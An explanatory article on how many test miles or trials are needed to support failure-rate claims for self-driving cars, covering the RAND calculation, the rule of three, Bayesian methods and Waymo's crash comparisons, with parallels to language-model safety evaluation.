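# How many miles prove a self-driving car safe, and what the answer means for claims about AI failure rates

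## What a failure-rate claim says

The hardware and software of a self-driving car, which engineers call an automated driving system (ADS), do all of the driving. Several companies now run such cars as taxis on American roads, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Regulators, insurers and passengers want to know whether the cars crash less often than human drivers do. This is hard to establish statistically because the crashes that matter most are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, that developers would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and for some purposes hundreds of billions, to answer the question by driving alone.

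Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have begun to publish similar figures on how often their products misbehave. The central statement in both fields is a rate claim, meaning a claim that a system fails at or below some frequency per unit of use.

Waymo claims on its public safety page that, over those 271.3 million miles, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, while human drivers on comparable streets would have had 3.77. A similar claim about a language model might be that, in ordinary use, it writes something its developer's policy forbids in fewer than one conversation in a million, and does so less often than the model it replaces. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but OpenAI has estimated rates of this kind. Its system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a release) includes estimated rates of disallowed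 content in conversations broadly representative of its recent traffic.

Both claims have the same four parts.

| Part | Driving claim | Language-model claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A crash in which any road user has a reported injury | A reply that breaks the developer's policy |
| Exposure unit | A mile with no human driver in the car | A conversation |
| Comparator | Human drivers in the same areas | The previous model |
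| Conditions covered | Surface streets in five metropolitan areas, through June 2026 | Ordinary use, as the previous model met it |

A failure rate can change with the definition of a failure, even if the system stays the same. Waymo must report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, any contact that results in property damage or an allegation of it, whereas most records of human crashes begin with a police report. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury figure to account for them. Similarly, Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a language model's measured harm rate depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and the sampling method as well as on the model, so a stricter judge can raise the rate even if the model hasn't changed.

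Without exposure, a count of events tells a reader very little. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The company put more cars on the road in the same period, so the tripling leaves open whether a mile in a Waymo became more dangerous, less dangerous or neither. Dividing by miles answers that. (Whether the mile is the best thing to divide by is a separate dispute, and for language models the right unit is less obvious still.)

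Dividing incidents by miles driven does not by itself make a comparison fair. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above raw incident reports, but adds that their validity still depends on how the researchers built the human benchmark and on whether geography and operating conditions match. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the same car could look excellent compared with San Francisco drivers and ordinary compared with Phoenix drivers. Test conditions also matter for language models. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

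### Observed rates and demonstrated bounds

Waymo's 0.67 is an observed rate, crashes divided by miles. The true rate, which the same cars would approach if they drove the same streets forever, could be somewhat higher or lower, because chance affects how many crashes happen in any stretch of driving. A demonstrated bound accounts for that chance. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

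To get from a count to a bound, statisticians need a model of how counts scatter, and for rare events they usually choose the Poisson distribution. Write $r$ for the true failure rate per trial (or per mile) and $n$ for the number of trials. The expected number of failures is then $rn$, and the probability of seeing exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(k) = \frac{(rn)^k e^{-rn}}{k!}.$$

The model assumes that failures are independent, so that one makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that the failure rate stays constant throughout the exposure. A software update partway through the count may change the rate, and a thousand rewordings of one test prompt are not a thousand independent trials.

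A Poisson count has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean, and Kalra and Paddock use this to put an approximate 95% interval of $x \pm 1.96\sqrt{x}$ around any count $x$ above about 30. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles corresponds to about 182 crashes, with an interval from about 156 to 208, or 0.57 to 0.77 per million miles. The human benchmark of 3.77 is far above this interval, so chance in Waymo's crash count cannot explain the gap, but a badly built benchmark still could, because the interval does not account for errors in the benchmark.

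### The rule of three

The approximation is inaccurate when the count is small and useless when it is zero. The square root of zero is zero, so the interval has zero width, which would wrongly imply that a system with no recorded failures never fails.

The remedy is to ask how bad the system could be and still have a fair chance of producing a clean record. Setting $k = 0$ in the Poisson formula leaves $e^{-rn}$, the probability of no failures at all. The higher the true rate, the smaller this probability. At some rate it falls to 5 percent, and a tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every rate above that one. So

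$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad rn = -\ln(0.05) \approx 3, \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three: with no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

If a system completes 1,000 trials with no failures, its observed failure rate is zero, but the 95 percent upper bound on its true rate is about 3 in 1,000. A system that fails 3 times in 1,000 on average would still complete 1,000 trials without a failure about 5 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would do so about 37 percent of the time. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

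The rule became widely known through medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a journal reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples above 30. For very small samples, it is better to use an exact version, which replaces $e^{-rn}$ with $(1-r)^n$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed. Kaur applies this version to language-model tests and finds that a tester needs 299 prompts with no harmful response to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, compared with 300 under the rule of three.

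The number 3 applies to a sample with no failures and a 95% confidence level. One failure raises it to about 4.7 at the same confidence level. With no failures, it is 4.6 at 99% confidence and only 0.7 at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock note the car industry sometimes accepts for components. A bound published without its confidence level is hard to interpret.

Waymo's observed rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is zero in three of its cities. The bounds below, which apply the rule of three to the miles Waymo reports, show why the difference between a rate and a bound matters.

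| City | Miles with no human driver | Observed rate per million miles | 95% upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.00 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The bound is well below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where a fleet exactly as dangerous as the local drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of the same clean record. Atlanta's zero is good news but weak evidence by itself. The case for Waymo on serious injuries depends on the five cities together, where the observed rates are 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

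People misread "95% confidence" as a 95 percent probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound. Kalra and Paddock explain in a note that once the data are in, the true rate either lies inside the interval or does not, and the 95 percent describes the method. If a hundred testers each ran 1,000 trials on a system that fails slightly more than 3 times in 1,000, about five of them would see no failures and publish a bound that is too low.

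The other mistake is to use the bound as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds, which people choose to be cautious, can backfire when used in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. Suppose none of ten kinds of failure occurs in 1,000 trials. Adding the ten separate bounds gives 30 in 1,000, while treating "any of the ten" as a single event, which also never happened, gives 3 in 1,000 from the same data.

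### False positives, false negatives and power

A bound limits one kind of error, the false positive. Suppose a company wants to show that its model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and decides to run 3,000 test conversations and release the model only if none fails. By the rule of three, a model that does not meet the standard has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing this test, which would be a false positive.

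A false negative occurs when a model meets the standard but fails the test. Kalra and Paddock observe that stakeholders may worry less about this error, but that it is serious for cars too, because it can delay a useful technology and leave people exposed to the risks of human driving for longer. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference, so a test with low power produces many false negatives.

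The zero-failure test has very low power. A model twice as good as the standard, with one failure in 2,000 conversations, would fail 1.5 times on average in 3,000 and has only a 22 percent chance of passing. A model would need to be about thirteen times better than the standard for the test to reach 80 percent power, the level Kalra and Paddock use in their main comparison. The company could increase the power by running more conversations and allowing a few failures. With 20,000 conversations and a limit of twelve failures, the chance of a false positive is about 4 percent and the model that is twice as good passes 79 percent of the time, but this takes almost seven times as much testing.

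Waymo explains statistical power on its safety page with a school exam. In a district where 300 of 1,000 students fail, the expected number of failures in a class of 20 is 6. If 10 fail, the 95% interval around that count runs from about 5 to 18, which includes 6, so the difference could be luck. If only 1 fails, the interval ends at about 5.6, which is below 6, so the class is better than the district at the 95% level. Comparing the class with a whole state of 100,000 students barely changes either result, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the class of 20. This is why Waymo can compare its hundreds of millions of miles with billions of human ones. The comparison is limited by the number of events in the smaller group and the size of the difference. So a finding of "no significant difference" in a small test is poor evidence that two systems are equally safe.

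### Level 4, and evidence before and after release

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver must supervise the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may ask a human to take over. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions but does not need a human to step in. A Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a human could. The stated conditions, such as places, roads, speeds and weather, are the car's operational design domain, or ODD.

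The right human benchmark depends on a car's level of automation, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Kalra and Paddock calculated their mileage figures for cars that can drive everywhere, so they used crash totals for the whole United States. They note that the same statistics work for other levels with a different human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the counties where it operates, leaves freeways out of the human figures, and weights the remaining human data by where its own cars drive. Its results support a claim about those streets only. For example, none of its current cities gets much snow, so the results are not evidence about driving in snow.

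The other distinction is whether the claim is made before or after release. Before release, a developer has to argue from test driving, simulation and other substitutes for real use. In 2016 Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, and developers almost always kept a trained operator behind the wheel. A crash that an operator prevents is not counted, so engineers had to work out afterwards what the car would have done by itself. Rider-only miles, Waymo's term for miles with no human driver, avoid this problem. But a company can collect them in large numbers only by putting the cars among the public, and the evidence was supposed to help it decide whether to do that.

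Waymo uses an internal process to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release, and separately uses crash rates after release to check whether that process got things right. It defends the process in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Language-model developers face the same gap. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests before release give limited evidence about how often a behavior will occur in use, because the tests cover too little, do not resemble real traffic, and are usually recognizable as tests. They propose taking anonymized conversations that people had with an earlier model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the bad replies. This gives the developer an expected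 rate before release, which they can compare with the rate in real conversations once the model is in use.

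## The 2016 RAND calculation: can test-driving prove safety?

Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used this as their main benchmark, along with 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By then, Google's test cars had been in 11 crashes over 1.3 million miles, two of which injured someone and none of which killed anyone. The absence of deaths was almost no evidence that the cars were safe, because human drivers would average about 0.014 deaths over that distance, and even a car ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87 percent chance of causing none.

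Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated how many miles would be enough in each of three cases, since the answer depends on what the miles are supposed to show.

### Three questions and their formulas

The easiest case is a fleet that never fails during the test. Let $R$ be the probability that a car gets through any one mile without a failure. A clean record over $n$ miles then supports the claim with confidence $C = 1 - R^n$. Solving for the miles gives

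$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the cars kill at most 1.09 people per 100 million miles, a tester sets $C = 0.95$ and $R = 1 - 0.0000000109$, and needs 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three in another form. The requirement is about 64 million miles at 50% confidence and about 422 million at 99%.

But a fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will probably kill somebody, even if it is safer than human drivers. So Kalra and Paddock next ask how far the cars must drive before testers can estimate their death rate to a given precision. The approximate 95% interval around a count of $x$ deaths has a half-width of $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a fraction of the count. For a precision of $\delta$, testers need

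$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ deaths}, \qquad n = \frac{x}{\lambda} \text{ miles},$$

where $\lambda$ is the death rate they expect. An estimate within 20 percent requires 96 deaths, and at the human rate it takes 8.8 billion miles to see that many. An estimate within 5 percent requires about 1,500 deaths and 141 billion miles.

What a regulator most wants to know is whether the cars are safer than people. Here Kalra and Paddock start from the hypothesis that they want to reject, that the cars' death rate is at least as high as the human rate $H$. They then suppose that the true rate is lower by some fraction $A$, so that it equals $(1-A)H$, and calculate the miles a test needs to detect this:

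$$n = (1-A)H\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{AH}\right)^2.$$

The two $z$ terms are numbers of standard deviations: $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence, and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. For a car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers, $n$ is 11.3 billion miles.

Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would average 124 deaths and the automated fleet 99. A count of 99 has a standard deviation of about 10, so the gap of 25 deaths is about two and a half standard deviations, which is the sum of 1.645 and 0.842. If the testers drop the requirement for 80 percent power, they can stop at 5 billion miles, where the expected counts are 54 and 43. The gap is then just wide enough to be significant if the fleet has exactly the expected number of deaths, so a fleet that really is 20 percent safer would fail the test half the time.

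Kalra and Paddock convert miles into years by imagining 100 cars that drive 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet, larger than any they knew of in 2016, would cover 21.9 million miles a year. Their results for all three benchmarks follow.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
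| A rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures and 95% confidence | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20 percent, with 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, with 95% confidence and 80 percent power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

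"Driving to Safety" concludes that developers cannot show by test-driving alone, at least before release, that their cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Lower injury and crash rates are easier to show, but a 100-car fleet would still need years unless the cars were at least about 25 percent better than human drivers.

### Why rarer failures and smaller improvements need more miles

The formula for comparing the cars with human drivers simplifies to

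$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2}\cdot\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{H}.$$

The human rate $H$ is in the denominator, so the required distance is shorter for more common kinds of failure. The statistical information comes from the failures, so a tester needs about 99 of them to detect a 20 percent improvement, whether they are deaths, injuries or dents. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testers can collect 99 of them in about one seventieth of the distance.

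The improvement $A$ is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the miles. If the cars improve on the human death rate by 5 percent instead of 20, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion, which would take the 100-car fleet nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock call this "almost ludicrous". The distance is so long because chance variation hides a 5 percent gap until the counts run into the thousands.

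They also remark that assessing cars becomes harder as the cars get better. This is true of measuring a car's own death rate, since a car that kills half as many people per mile has to drive twice as far to produce 96 deaths. It is also true of showing that this year's software is safer than last year's. But it is false for the comparison with human drivers once the car is much safer than they are, because $A$ is then large and the required distance shrinks. Waymo's 271.3 million miles, for example, would be far too few to detect a 20 percent reduction in deaths but might be enough to detect a very large one.

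Common events take far fewer miles to measure than rare ones, so the usual substitute for counting crashes is counting disengagements, when a human test driver takes over from the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found them useful for planning tests. But they warn against reading a falling rate as proof of safety. As the software improves, the test driver may come to trust it, pay less attention and fail to take over when needed. A company that wants a good figure also has a reason to reduce disengagements without making the car safer.

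### Why the totals are optimistic

Kalra and Paddock say they set up the comparison to find the fewest miles that could be enough. They treat the human rate as exact and known, though they give three reasons why it is not.

The first is that one year's death count gives only an estimate of the underlying rate. This matters little for deaths, since a count of 32,719 has a standard deviation of about 181, or half a percent.

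Underreporting is a bigger problem. One study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes go unreported, and they give 103 injuries per 100 million miles as a possible truer figure instead of 77. A higher human rate would by itself shorten the test for a 20 percent improvement in injuries from 161 million miles to about 120 million. But nobody is sure which rate is right. A car with 82 injuries per 100 million miles is 20 percent safer than human drivers if the true figure is 103 and 7 percent more dangerous if it is 77, and no amount of test-driving can show which figure is correct.

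The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. In the United States it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, or about 2.4 percent a year, and much of the improvement came from better-designed vehicles. If that decline continued, a car 20 percent safer than the drivers of 2013 would be no safer than the drivers of nine years later, when the 100-car fleet would still need about 490 more years of testing.

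The length of the test also depends on which human drivers the automated cars are compared with. Kalra and Paddock include motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users in general. They justify this by saying that automated cars might eventually replace all kinds of travel. But a comparison with cars alone would lower the human death rate and lengthen the test.

A lower safety standard would shorten the test without new evidence. A society might accept automated cars so long as they are at most slightly worse than human drivers, while expecting them to be better. Statisticians call a test of this standard a non-inferiority test. Kalra and Paddock mention it without giving numbers, but we can calculate them with their formula. If the cars are really 20 percent safer and the test only has to show that they are no more than 10 percent worse, the required distance falls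 from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. The 100-car fleet would still need more than 200 years to drive that far.

### The same argument about aircraft software in 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone applied it to cars. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from the requirement that an airliner suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it looks, because across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with 30-year lives it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure from each critical system, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

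Their method is Bayesian, which means that they start with an observer's beliefs about the failure rate (the prior) and use the test results to update them (giving the posterior). Take an observer with no opinion at all, who watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that this observer should give the program a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of running for a further $t$ hours without a failure. When $t$ equals $t_0$ this is one half. So a thousand hours of perfect operation justify only an even bet on another thousand. An observer who wants an even bet on a billion hours has to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

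In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system that has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

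Both papers also consider whether testers can speed up the process by fixing each fault as it appears. The benefit shrinks over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the program's average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

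Proving safety by testing is less difficult for cars than for airliners. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 deaths per billion hours, so matching it is a standard hundreds of times less strict than the one for airliners. Cars are also cheap enough to test by the hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest avoiding the problem by requiring less of the software. British guidelines for nuclear power told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. Airliner certification guidelines abandoned numerical software error rates and relied on good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini do not think this provides the assurance that the original numerical target required.

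### Licensing a new car and judging a fleet

The RAND argument is still controversial among safety engineers. In December 2025, the security writer Schneier presented it in *AI vs. Human Drivers* alongside a neurosurgeon's claim that driverless cars are a public health breakthrough. Ladkin (2025) then asked for comments on the System Safety mailing list, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, because some members had been doing such calculations for decades. After reading the RAND paper, Ladkin was disappointed that it cited neither of the 1993 papers.

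Jones (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock made simplistic assumptions and seemed to have picked numbers to support a conclusion. He also complained that they did not connect their numbers to human accidents. That complaint is wrong, because their benchmarks are the American accident rates for 2013.

His better objection was that the calculation assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. He pointed out that Tesla had been selling more than a million cars a year, and called the 400-year figure "just silly".

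The arithmetic is correct. Strigini (2025), the co-author of the 1993 paper, answered that Jones had changed the question. Kalra and Paddock ask how to show that a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, while Jones asks whether a car already there in large numbers has proved safe enough. Strigini compared the problem to certifying airliners. The American aviation regulator can see from the records that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when it certifies a new type, it has to judge whether that type will have a low rate too or will be one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers find the design defects.

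In Jones's scenario, the 100,000 cars are already the mass release that the test was supposed to authorize. His figure therefore does not support test-driving as a condition of release, but it shows that the RAND table's estimates run to centuries because the table assumes a small fleet. Once a company has thousands of cars in service, it can collect in a few years the evidence that Kalra and Paddock thought out of reach.

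Another dispute was about the assumption that nothing changes during the test. Chambers (2025) argued that every new line of code, or new parameter in a neural network, invalidates a safety claim based on operating hours. Strigini agreed that the assumption is normally false, but defended the calculation because it shows what the evidence could support under the best possible conditions. If a company's mileage is too low to prove its claim when every mile counts, it is certainly too low when some of the miles are out of date.

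### Counting evidence from before the road test

Jones had also noted that about 30 percent of accidents involve alcohol, which does not impair automated cars. This is a reason to expect the cars to be safer regardless of how far they have driven, but the RAND formulas do not account for it. They also leave out simulation results and any simple backup system that engineers have thoroughly checked and that stops the car if the main software fails.

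Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a way to include such evidence. (Strigini is one of the colleagues.) In ordinary Bayesian statistics an assessor has to state a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, so people tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve, and when the data contain few failures or none the answer depends heavily on that choice. The method Zhao and colleagues use, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for only three numbers:

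- the engineering goal $\epsilon$, which is the failure rate the developers were aiming for
- the assessor's confidence $\theta$, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal
- a floor $p_l$, which is a rate no car could beat, because tires burst and engines fail even when the software is perfect

Infinitely many priors fit these three numbers. The method's result is the lowest confidence in the car that any of them gives after the test.

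In their example the aim is to show with 95% confidence that the car's death rate $p$ is no higher than the human one, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets it. With no deaths in the test, the most pessimistic prior allows just two possibilities. Either the car only just meets the goal, with probability 90 percent, or it is only just worse than a human driver, with probability 10 percent. (A much worse car would be a less pessimistic assumption, because the test would soon expose it.)

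The odds in favor of the good car therefore start at 9 to 1, and for 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1. Every mile without a death is slightly more likely with the good car than with the bad one, so after $n$ such miles the odds are

$$9\,e^{(p-\epsilon)n}.$$

Setting this equal to 19 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p-\epsilon} = \frac{0.747}{1.079\times 10^{-8}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles},$$

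a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND calculation.

The reduction in test miles depends almost entirely on $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues find that if the assessor starts with only 10 percent confidence, the car needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure. Their formula gives about 273 million miles for an assessor who starts at 50 percent, and none for one who starts at 95 percent. The method can therefore shorten the road test only by relying on whatever persuaded the assessor beforehand.

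The main question is what, if anything, could justify 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest verified backup systems, simulation, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such a record can support. If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ previous products, an assessor who started with no opinion should give the next product a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding. This reaches 90 percent after eight successes out of eight, provided that the new product resembles the old ones. No company has eight earlier driving systems with a proven death rate 100 times below the human one. The confidence would therefore have to come mostly from the backup system, which is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, and from an argument that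 it would catch nearly every dangerous mistake the main software makes.

A death also raises the required mileage far more under this method than under RAND's. Under the RAND approach, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. With the same assumptions as in the 69-million example, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death. This is because the most pessimistic prior then puts the assessor's 90 percent on a nearly perfect car, with one death per quadrillion miles, and a single death nearly rules that car out. An assessor who could justify a higher floor for the death rate would need fewer miles. Whatever the car's record, the method never supports a claim that the car is better than the engineering goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that.

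Like Kalra and Paddock, Zhao and colleagues assume in this example that failures are independent and the failure rate is constant. They also extend the method to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 percent confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. It can need more because the 90 percent confidence in the engineering goal applied to the old version, and the assessor has a weaker belief about the new one. This is a more useful answer than Chambers's rule that earlier miles stop counting after any change, although it depends on an honest estimate of how likely the change is to have made things worse.

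### What Kalra and Paddock recommended

Kalra and Paddock wanted other methods to supplement test-driving, such as accelerated testing, simulation, mathematical modeling, and tests of how a car behaves in chosen situations. Even with all of these, they thought it might be impossible to establish a car's safety before release. They did not argue for keeping automated cars off the roads until the cars had driven 11 billion test miles.

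They therefore recommended pilot studies as an intermediate step before widespread use. They suggested that developers, insurers, the government and consumers form partnerships to share the liability if a pilot goes badly. They also wanted regulators to use what they call planned adaptive regulation, which means planning from the outset to revise safety requirements as evidence comes in. Pilot studies would produce the evidence, and safety boards would review it on a schedule before regulators made changes.

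Unlike a simulation, a pilot exposes people on the road to a car whose death rate nobody yet knows. Strigini raised this on the mailing list when he mentioned a different RAND report, which favors early adoption because it could make the roads much safer sooner. He noted that even if that forecast is right, transferring risk between present and future road users raises an ethical question.

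## Measuring after release: Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

Waymo has in effect run the pilot study that Kalra and Paddock recommended. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and drove far more miles each year.

The best argument for this approach is that common crashes expose an unsafe car before it has driven far enough to kill many people. Waymo's cars covered about 850,000 rider-only miles in 2021 and 2022. If they had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have killed 0.09 people on average over that distance, based on RAND's benchmark. If they had also been ten times as likely to crash, they would have had about 35 crashes bad enough for a police report instead of three or four, and the company would have noticed within months.

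The table below shows how the evidence built up. The crash counts and miles come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The last column multiplies Waymo's miles in each city and year by the human crash rate there.

| Year | Rider-only miles | Waymo crashes that a person would have reported to the police | Crashes expected from human drivers |
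|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.33 million | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 0.52 million | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2023 | 9.12 million | 16 | 37 |
| 2024 | 39.99 million | 47 | 165 |

At the end of 2022, Waymo's record was encouraging but weak evidence, because a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had a 13 percent chance of one crash or none. A year later, Waymo's total was 17 crashes, against about 41 expected at the human rate, a gap that luck cannot plausibly explain. Waymo then expanded more than fourfold in 2024.

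The argument depends on the assumption that a dangerous car also has many ordinary crashes. But a car could be more careful than people in normal traffic and still handle a rare situation terribly, and keeping the fleet small would limit the harm but not prevent it. Teoh and colleagues recall two cases that ended driverless programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

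### Waymo's published comparisons

The first large comparison came from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, examined 7.14 million rider-only miles driven through October 2023 in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Over those miles, that is about four such crashes, where human drivers would have had about twenty. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, put Waymo's rate of injury crashes 80 percent lower than human drivers' and its rate of police-reported crashes 55 percent lower. Waymo (2023) had announced reductions of 85 and 57 percent from the first version.

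*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the same team in the same journal, extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles, through January 2025. With eight times the mileage, the team could test rarer outcomes, and found that Waymo also had significantly fewer serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments. They also divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95% interval, 87 to 99 percent). Waymo was not significantly worse in any type, but this is weak evidence for rare types, such as head-on collisions, because there were too few events to detect a difference reliably.

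Waymo now updates the comparison on its safety page. Its figures for 271.3 million miles through June 2026 work out to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,023, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the published percentages imply 3 against about 58, a reduction of 95 percent. Even if 3 is at the low end of what Waymo's cars would normally produce, the reduction is still about 85 percent. In late October, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) still gave 271.3 million miles as the latest total and put the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter.

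The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected from human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The gap between Waymo and human drivers also differs between cities, mostly because human crash rates do. Waymo's own injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how Waymo calculates that benchmark.

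### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo first counts its own crashes, using the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to file since 2021 for crashes involving automated driving. It counts every report that alleges an injury to anyone, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. For serious injuries, it also requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded someone as incapacitated or killed. If it cannot get the police report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so the serious-injury count may be slightly low.

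The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars hit each other while avoiding it, the crash would not count against Waymo.

To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers take state records of police-reported crashes in the same counties, keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, and divide by the state's estimate of miles driven. For both Waymo and human drivers, they count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so that the units match.

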